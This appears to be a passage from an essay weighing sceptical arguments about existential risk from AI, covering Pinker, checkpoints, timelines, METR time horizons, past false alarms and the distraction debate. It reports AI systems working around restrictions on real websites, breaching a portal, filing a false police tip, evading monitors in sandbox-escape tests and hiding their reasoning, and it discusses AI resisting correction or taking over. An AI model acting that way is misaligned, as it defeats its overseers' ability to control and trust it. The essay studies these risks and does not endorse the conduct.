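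In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and evening must have been alive in the afternoon. He also said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander treats this as the same mistake for a third time, which is a little unfair, because someone can doubt that progress will be exponential without denying progress. Measured abilities have grown roughly exponentially since then, though, so Pinker was still wrong about the rate.

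An opponent picked these examples, so they are not a complete record. But they are more useful than most lists of failed predictions because the misses are connected to the theory Pinker is defending. If every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, someone still has to find out which ones. The theory gave Pinker no grounds for guessing that AI would remain unable to count trophies. His record is therefore a good reason to ignore his predictions about what AI will not be able to do, but it has no bearing on whether knowledge requires experiment.

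### Knowledge takes experiment and time

The point about experiment is the best part of Pinker's case. A mind cannot deduce from first principles how a new drug will affect the liver or how a particular army will respond to a blackout. Somebody has to try it or watch it happen, and thinking faster helps only with the rest of the work. Suppose that experiments take up a share f of the time a project needs, and that AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

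S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a ten-year project includes four years of experiments, f is 0.4. An AI that does all the other work a thousand times faster cuts the total to four years and about two days, so S is only about 2.5. Sceptics are right to dismiss stories in which a superintelligence invents a new physics over a weekend and uses it to seize the planet, because those stories ignore this limit.

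The need to learn by experiment limits AI systems much less in some fields than in others. Mathematics needs no laboratory. An attempt to break into a computer is itself an experiment, and it can take less than a second, cost almost nothing and run in thousands of copies at once. So Pinker's argument is least reassuring about hacking, the area where AI systems have already caused trouble. A system can also use what people have already found out, or pay them to run experiments for it. And scientists had to learn by experiment too, yet they built nuclear weapons, so this limit doesn't show that a system is harmless.

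A related argument is that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns. *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, an email exchange between Hanania and Pinker that Hanania published, discusses this subject. The argument is plausible for problems like long-range weather forecasting, where small errors in the data grow until they ruin the forecast, however clever the forecaster is. It is less plausible for contests, where a player who understands the game only somewhat better may still win nearly every time. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%.

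If Pinker is right about experiment, a dangerous system would probably develop more slowly and more visibly than in the most alarming stories. That lowers p, but it also raises r, the share of the risk that people can remove, because they would have longer to notice and correct problems. So his best argument that the danger is small is also an argument that safety work could succeed.

### Machines without a will

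Pinker has also long argued, including in *Enlightenment Now*, that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. He says a system's skill at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals it has. In his view, people want power partly because they descend from animals that competed for it, and an engineer has no reason to build the same desire into a machine. In the exchange with Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

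Pinker is right that intelligence does not produce ambition by itself. But the fourth step of the argument for concern needs only instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different final goals to share intermediate goals such as self-preservation. Readers discussing the debate on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, thought he might never have come across this idea. They may be right, but the idea still needs defending, because it doesn't apply to every machine.

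A system has reason to resist correction only if it has a goal that takes time to reach, can recognise that people may stop it, and expects resistance to serve the goal better than compliance. A program that translates one sentence and then halts meets none of these conditions. An agent that was rewarded in training for finishing tasks and now works on a project for a week meets at least the first. The claim that machines don't want anything is therefore a risky assumption about such an agent, even if it is a fair description of a calculator. If the agent obstructs people in order to finish its project, the effect on them is the same whether or not it really wants to finish.

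Pinker also finds the standard story incoherent because, he argues, it requires a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but too stupid to realise that its makers did not want to be turned into paperclips. Melanie Mitchell similarly told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system wouldn't care about human values. The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. A good tax lawyer, for example, knows exactly what the legislature intended and uses the loophole anyway. Alexander's version, as Robbins summarises it, is that training can give a machine goals its builders never intended, by teaching it the wrong general lesson or a shortcut to the reward.

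The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more careful version of the objection in 2022. They argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at choosing means to given ends. The claim that AI will outgrow human control is about general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether an end is worth pursuing. If so, the two claims do not combine into a valid argument. This is a problem for anyone who moves from "far more intelligent than us" to "single-mindedly devoted to paperclips" without noticing the change of meaning. But the argument can be repaired by using the instrumental sense throughout, because enough skill at choosing means may be all that a system needs to escape control. Also, people who do reflect on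 their goals often keep bad ones.

### What AI systems have done without being asked

Some of the danger is already documented. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses a case in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. Korman concludes that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". This may well be the right reading of the breach, but it still treats AI as dangerous, so it doesn't support the claim that there is no danger.

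Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers unintended actions that its model Claude took on real websites, a few of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an incident from July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website.

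These cases count against Samuel's view that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. They also support a weak version of the fourth step, because a system working on a task treated a restriction as an obstacle to get past. They do not show that Claude wanted power, or that it had any aim that outlasted its task. The false murder tip looks more like a blunder than a scheme, since it is hard to see what a machine with its own plans would gain from it. The cases also do not show that Claude could take anything over, since the tip was so unconvincing that it ended up marked as spam. Because the collection contains only failures, it is a poor guide to how often a system fails.

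The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a different kind of evidence in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. The institute found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In another test, researchers told models to break out of weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely. Recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

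Here the models were following instructions, so the test measured what they could do, not what they were inclined to do. Anthropic's cases involved a model acting unasked, but they did little harm. Together, the two do not show that AI systems want to escape and know how. But anyone who claims that machines cannot become dangerous because they have no will has to explain why they already get around restrictions that nobody told them to evade.

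One argument is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or gullibility, so curing those failings would remove the threat. Since there are plenty of other reasons to cure them, the argument goes, there is little need to study takeover by AI. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Argument from Human Frailty.

The last step is weak because people may have to study how a takeover could happen to know which failings matter. Swoboda and colleagues also imagine researchers who each act sensibly but whose combined results are dangerous. If the defender calls that a human failing too, then so is every accident with any technology, and the argument is true but trivial. It is fair to hold Anthropic responsible for what Claude did, but Anthropic then had to do safety research to find out how Claude had got round its restrictions.

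### "Don't build one" and "turn it off"

Other sceptics accept nearly all of the points so far but trust people to stop a dangerous AI. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", and that the simple way to deal with it is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and start turning computers off. By 2023 he thought that AI did pose an existential risk, though he was more worried about misuse than about superintelligence.

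Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks with others into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after development had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being unable to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
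3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent the danger or reduce it.

The conclusion is that people can prevent an existential threat from superintelligence by making the right decisions at these points.

The first premise is plausible, and it follows from much of what Pinker says about knowledge and time. Swoboda and colleagues doubt parts of the second, because a superintelligence might not need anyone to grant it resources or weapons. It could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and spread backup copies of itself. But much of this reply's force comes from defining a superintelligence as a system that plans and persuades far better than people. Pinker would answer that such a system would not appear suddenly, and that its weaker predecessors would fail visibly. The incidents of 2026 support him on this, since they were visible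 and led Anthropic to tighten its controls.

The third premise is the weakest. A checkpoint is an opportunity only if people recognise it, agree on what to do and can still do it. Checkpoints are hard to recognise because new abilities can appear without warning and developers understand little of how their models work. Even crude failures take time to notice. According to Fortune, it took two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip in Philadelphia.

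Agreement is difficult because each company loses by stopping alone. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause was an attempt to use a checkpoint, and that none of the leading companies joined it. The heads of some of those companies now support slowing down, which makes agreement easier to imagine, but the companies still compete with one another and with China.

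The argument also makes it easy to overlook that the checkpoints can fail together. Suppose there are five checkpoints, and each stops a dangerous system 70% of the time. If they are independent, the chance of a system getting past all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Now suppose one dangerous system in ten is good at hiding what it is, and each checkpoint misses it 90% of the time. The rest are slightly easier to catch, so the average stays at 70%. The chance of getting past all five rises to about 6%, roughly 25 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the systems that hide. Extra checkpoints therefore add much less safety than they seem to if a system that can fool people once can fool them repeatedly. The UK institute's findings matter here because better concealment would weaken several checkpoints at once.

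Pinker's November essay opens with a story from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project in 2025. In its darker ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker quotes this to show how fantastic such forecasts are, and jokes that the most likely year, 2027, was then about six weeks away. The joke is misleading because *AI 2027* gave that year as the most likely date for very capable AI to arrive, and the extinction in the passage he quotes happens three years later.

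The story is very detailed, and every added detail makes it less likely to come true. It also assumes biological weapons that work almost perfectly the first time, and Pinker's point about experiment applies to that assumption. The story is stronger as a reply to the checkpoints argument than as a prediction. In it, people let the AI through each checkpoint because everything is going well.

The dispute over chips and electricity depends on the same question. Pinker, according to Robbins, sees AI's reliance on people for hardware and power as insurance against disaster, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article by Blake Richards and others that Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argues that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. This argument is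 strong while AI depends on people, and nobody is close to a fully automated economy. But the dependence would not protect people after it ended. Even before then, a system could need people to keep working without needing them to be in charge.

People could still use every one of these checkpoints, and "don't build one" may be the best advice about superintelligence. But to follow it, they would have to decide which systems are too dangerous to build, find out whether a rival was building one, and agree on how to respond. Someone who trusts humanity to intervene in time is relying on other people to do that work, so they cannot consistently say it isn't worth discussing.

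## Answering the claim that it is too early and past alarms were false

Many people who accept that AI could become dangerous still think the discussion can wait. Some say the danger is so distant that nothing anyone does now will help, which in the test p × r × L > c means r is close to zero. Others say that people have warned about AI for decades and nothing terrible has happened, so the latest warnings are poor evidence that p is high.

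### Mars in 2015 and jet travel in 1925

Andrew Ng compared AI risk with overpopulation on Mars in an interview with the news site Fusion. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) lists the interview under 27 February 2015, and Splinter's page of the same title has the full text. Ng said that Mars might be crowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on something so far away. He was still making the comparison in March 2017 (Stanford GSB, 2017).

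One reason Ng gave for thinking human-level AI was distant was that translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English than any person could read, yet still translated much worse than people did. The example is dated, but people still learn from much less data than machines do, which was his broader point.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in a *Financial Times* interview that regulating the leading AI models would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before jet aircraft existed. He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. Today in the Markets reprints these remarks, and PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates the interview to 19 October 2023. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes a fuller version, in which he expects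 engineers to make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. He says small mistakes might hurt some people on the way but "will not wipe out humanity".

### Why a distant danger may need early work

Stuart Russell usually replies with an asteroid analogy. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in several decades, nobody would say it was too soon to worry, because a defence takes time to build. He is right that when to start depends on how long preparation takes. But astronomers would know the asteroid's path and roughly its size, so engineers would know what they had to deflect. Ng complained that he had nothing comparable to work on.

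Uncertainty about the date is a better reply. If dangerous AI arrives in A years, preparation takes d years, and people wait w years before starting, then

P(too late) = P(A < w + d)

Suppose an objector thinks that dangerous AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, with the same chance every year until it does, and that preparation takes ten years. If people start now, the chance that it arrives before they finish preparing is 1 − 0.5^(10/40), or about 16%. If they wait 20 years, the chance is 1 − 0.5^(30/40), or about 41%. So thinking that dangerous AI is "probably decades away" is not a good enough reason to wait unless the objector is also nearly sure of the date or believes that early work achieves nothing.

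Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, answered the "many decades" argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He points out that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up. He adds that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away. But if experts are bad at predicting dates, those who now expect AGI soon may also be wrong, and Bengio accepts that progress could stall.

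The history of aviation partly supports LeCun. Nobody in 1925 could have written good rules for pressurised jet cabins. Engineers learned how fatigue could crack them after two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954. But under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, United States officials began to license pilots, inspect aircraft and investigate accidents. The habits and institutions they developed for propeller planes were in place when jets came. Early rules can therefore help with machines that nobody has designed yet, provided they deal more with inspection and reporting than with engineering details. Learning from crashes also requires that people are still able to learn after the worst one, and the two sides disagree about whether that would be true of AI.

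Ng's remark that he had nothing productive to work on was reasonable in 2015. It is hard to defend today, because researchers can now test on real models whether an AI gets round restrictions or evades a monitor. Their results may not apply to later systems, though. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun sees large language models as essentially a dead end and thinks better AI will need "world models" that predict the results of actions. If he is right, some of today's safety research will be wasted. Even if he is wrong, some of it may go out of date, because methods that depend on reading a model's written reasoning become less useful as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This lowers r, but not to zero, since incident reporting and independent testing don't depend on a particular model design.

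### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of pace is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, takes a skilled person. It then has an AI attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b describes how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the value of t at which the AI succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours or that it is reliable on a two-hour job. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%.

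In March 2025, the longest tasks AI models could finish were ones that take a person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

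Outside checks support the trend better than they support the exact hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason not to read a steady doubling as steady growth in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has units of equal size, so claims that AI is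 "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" are both hard to justify.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

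METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

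The AI companies' own records show a similar gap. When OpenAI's staff give its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on real work, far short of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam uses internal data to estimate horizons at an 80% success rate, and gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

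An 80% threshold is strict for real work. If a quarter of the requests were impossible or badly explained, no AI could reach 80%, however short the tasks were. Even if Naam is right about OpenAI, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is an 18-month delay at METR's rate. The delay would be much longer if the gap keeps growing, and Naam finds that it has roughly tripled since June.

His figures seriously weaken the case for being sure that superintelligence will arrive next year. They offer little support for putting off the discussion for a generation, because they describe machines that already do part of an AI researcher's job. People who answer the "too early" argument should claim only that the date is uncertain and could be soon. They don't need a forecast for 2027, and they will lose credibility if they rely on one that fails.

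### Warnings that did not come true

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay can't explain why so little happened, since two graduate students had published their own copy of the model in August. The danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared, and sceptics can fairly call this a false alarm. But OpenAI had described the decision as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Its warning was also about spam and deception, not extinction, and people have since used much stronger models for both.

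Forecast dates for superhuman AI have also passed without it arriving. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, and he said its benefits depended on people being able to control it. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. That period ended in 2023, but Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, so his wider forecast could still prove correct.

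*AI 2027* shows how hard it can be to score a forecast, because the result depends on what one measures. In the same 2025 discussion as tdo's figures for GPT-5, a reader pointed out that the scenario had AI reaching 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of the month, when it was at 75%. By November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was describing progress as several months ahead of the scenario, because METR had estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons for real work are more than 100 times too long, which would make its forecast far too fast.

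### What 20 false alarms are worth

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating how often something happens from a short record. If it has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose there have been 20 warnings of AI catastrophe and all were false. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance that the next warning is true at (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 4.5%. With no past warnings, the rule gives 1/2, so the false alarms have lowered the estimate a great deal, and the objector is right to count them.

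But a 4.5% risk is still worth discussing. It is 45 times the 0.1% risk used earlier to illustrate the test, and if work could remove a thousandth of it, the expected gain would be about 364,000 lives. The rule also gives about a 32% chance that at least one of the next ten warnings is true. Defenders of AI safety shouldn't quote these numbers as estimates of the real risk, though, because the rule would give the same 4.5% after twenty failed predictions of an alien invasion.

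The number comes largely from the rule's assumptions. Before any evidence is counted, the rule assumes that every rate of true warnings, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely, which gives most predictions of catastrophe far too high a probability to begin with. It also assumes that every warning has the same chance of being true, but that chance changes for warnings about AI because the systems keep getting stronger. If 20 lorries have crossed a bridge safely, that is good evidence about the next lorry of the same weight, but much weaker evidence about one ten times heavier. Similarly, GPT-2's harmlessness is little evidence about whether a system that can break into computers is safe.

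The estimate depends on which warnings are counted. A sceptic who includes every religious and technological doomsday might count 200 failures, which gives 1/202, or 0.5%. Someone who counts only five specific warnings about advanced AI gets 1/7, or 14%. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. A fair approach is to agree on the class before counting, and to include the warnings that came true. If the class covers all serious harm from AI, for example, it includes warnings that AI agents would break out of test environments, which OpenAI's models did in 2026. One true warning among 20 would double the estimate from 1/22 to 2/22, or about 9%.

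Past false alarms about extinction are also hard to interpret, because nobody would survive a true one to look back on it. If a fraction q of such warnings were true, the chance of 20 false ones in a row would be (1 − q)^20, which is small when q is large. But among people who are alive to count, the chance of finding that all 20 were false is 100%, whatever q is. On this view, humanity's survival so far is no evidence about the risk. Some philosophers disagree. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has strong reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

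People who answer the false-alarm argument should use this point sparingly, because it applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. An AI disaster that killed a million people would have left survivors to observe it. None has been observed, and that does count in the sceptic's favour.

### The Year 2000 bug

A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could confuse 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs in the late 1990s, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded the problem had been a hoax.

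Engineers who repaired the Y2K bug, such as the British software specialist Martyn Thomas, say that little went wrong because they had fixed it. They have good evidence that the fault was real. Before 2000, anyone could set a test computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, and some faults that the repairs missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Sceptics point out that countries and small businesses that had prepared much less also had few serious problems, and the Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary. The engineers can reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had repaired. Both sides can be partly right, since the danger could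 have been real and some of the spending still unnecessary.

The dispute suggests two checks for any warning that did not come true: whether anyone showed the fault in a test before the deadline, and what happened to people who ignored the warning. The warning about GPT-2 does badly on the second check, because an unrestricted copy did no visible harm. Someone who wants to credit safety work with preventing an AI disaster needs evidence of this kind, because without it no outcome could refute the claim that the disaster would otherwise have happened.

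### When a bad record should count

A missed prediction should lower trust in a forecaster more if the forecaster was confident. Suppose one person gives three unrelated disasters a 10% chance each, another gives them 90% each, and none of them happens. If the first person's odds were right, the chance that none would happen was 0.9³, or about 73%, so the misses give little reason to distrust that person. If the second person's odds were right, the chance was 0.1³, or one in a thousand. People who repeatedly predict disaster by a certain date with near certainty, and then move the date without explaining what they got wrong, deserve distrust.

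A poor record counts most against a new claim that depends on the same judgement. Good's and Vinge's wrong forecasts are a reason to doubt confident predictions of when superintelligence will arrive. They provide almost no evidence about whether such a system would resist correction, because neither forecast tested that.

The track record of people who expected slow progress also matters. Bengio has admitted he was wrong about ChatGPT, and Pinker wrongly predicted what language models would learn to do. It is too early for Ng's forecast of "hundreds of years" to have been proved wrong, so it is not yet evidence that he forecasts well.

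## Answering the claim that AI safety distracts from present harms

Someone can accept that AI may become dangerous, perhaps soon, and still want people to stop discussing it. People who make this distraction argument claim that the discussion takes attention away from harms AI does now, such as fraud, biased decisions and pollution from data centres, and that c is therefore large in the test p × r × L > c.

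### What the critics say

The best-known version of this claim is *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial from June 2023. The editorial argues that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them, and that it also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

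Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has made similar arguments for years. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she complains that company leaders advertise their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable the systems are. She says they want to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. Her point about liability deserves weight, because courts have long experience with manufacturers who sell faulty products, and describing a product as a machine with plans of its own can make it seem that nobody is responsible for the harm it causes.

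Other critics name the harms they think people are ignoring. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) discusses data centres and AI weapons. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, is about armies already using AI to direct weapons with minimal human oversight. Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) covers the environmental harm caused by data centres, which Gebru says aren't really necessary.

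The AI critic Gary Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* in September 2026, after the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned on CNN that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against personal attacks and says superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. But he thinks a decade of what he calls "Doomer" talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time they hear that AI will kill everyone. He adds that safety advocates have raised perhaps a billion dollars without producing a working solution to the central problem.

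Some critics believe that AI companies promote the distraction on purpose. The distraction argument could hold even if they don't, because an honest warning can draw attention away from other things as well as a cynical one can.

### The premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, it leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
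2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

The argument's conclusion is that AI safety distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find its first premise largely unsupported, mostly because correlation doesn't establish causation. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that, and it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. Executives dominate policy discussions in the tobacco and energy industries too, although they normally play down the risks.

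Events after 2023 also count against Marcus's version. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how public talk of extinction faded once people started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Investors stayed interested during this lull, and OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025. Fear may still have helped the companies, but they could evidently raise enormous sums without much of it.

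The reconstruction is a little unfair to the critics, though, because it ties their case to four particular effects. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and others in Noema, contains a simpler version. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so one gripping subject can draw everyone at once, even with no executives involved.

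Whether it harms other subjects depends on how much the total grows. Let T be all the attention that people pay to AI, and s the share of it that goes to present harms, so that present harms receive s × T. If talk of extinction increases the total by a fraction g and changes the share from s₀ to s₁, present harms lose attention only if

s₁ × (1 + g) < s₀

Suppose present harms had 80% of the news coverage of AI, and stories about extinction cut this to 60%. Present harms would still get more coverage than before if total coverage of AI grew by more than a third. But a parliamentary session has a fixed number of hours, and a foundation has a fixed annual budget. If the total available for AI is fixed in this way, any fall in the share for present harms is a real loss. The usual reply, that people can worry about two things at once, therefore works much better for the public than for a committee.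 Whether AI safety distracts from present harms needs separate evidence for public concern, for money and staff, and for lawmaking.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

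In each study, three groups read five headlines with opening lines about AI: one group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms, and the third about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

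The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
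| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm rose, although only one of those rises was clearly more than chance. If existential headlines distracted people, the ratings should have fallen. In the third study, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

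The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it has an obvious explanation, since a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction. Study 3 did not replicate the fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42 but compatible with one of 0.1. The paper's title is firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as mixed. They found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is weaker than evidence that there is none.

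The experiments also measured what people think after reading five headlines once, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget among applicants. The results therefore answer the claim that frightening stories make the public forget about bias and job losses, but not the claim that AI safety takes money or parliamentary time away from work on present harms.

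Search data from 2023 provide rougher evidence on the same question over a longer period. *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) estimates how far Google searches for 14 harms, critics and organisations moved with interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp. For ten of the 14, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose with interest in existential risk. When that interest rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Grunewald mentions only copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, but by his own figures "AI ethics"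 is one too.

He admits that his model is inaccurate, because some unmeasured event could have affected several of these searches at once. The rise in searches for Bender is also ambiguous, because she is a prominent opponent of extinction talk. People may have looked her up because of that dispute and learned little about the harms she studies.

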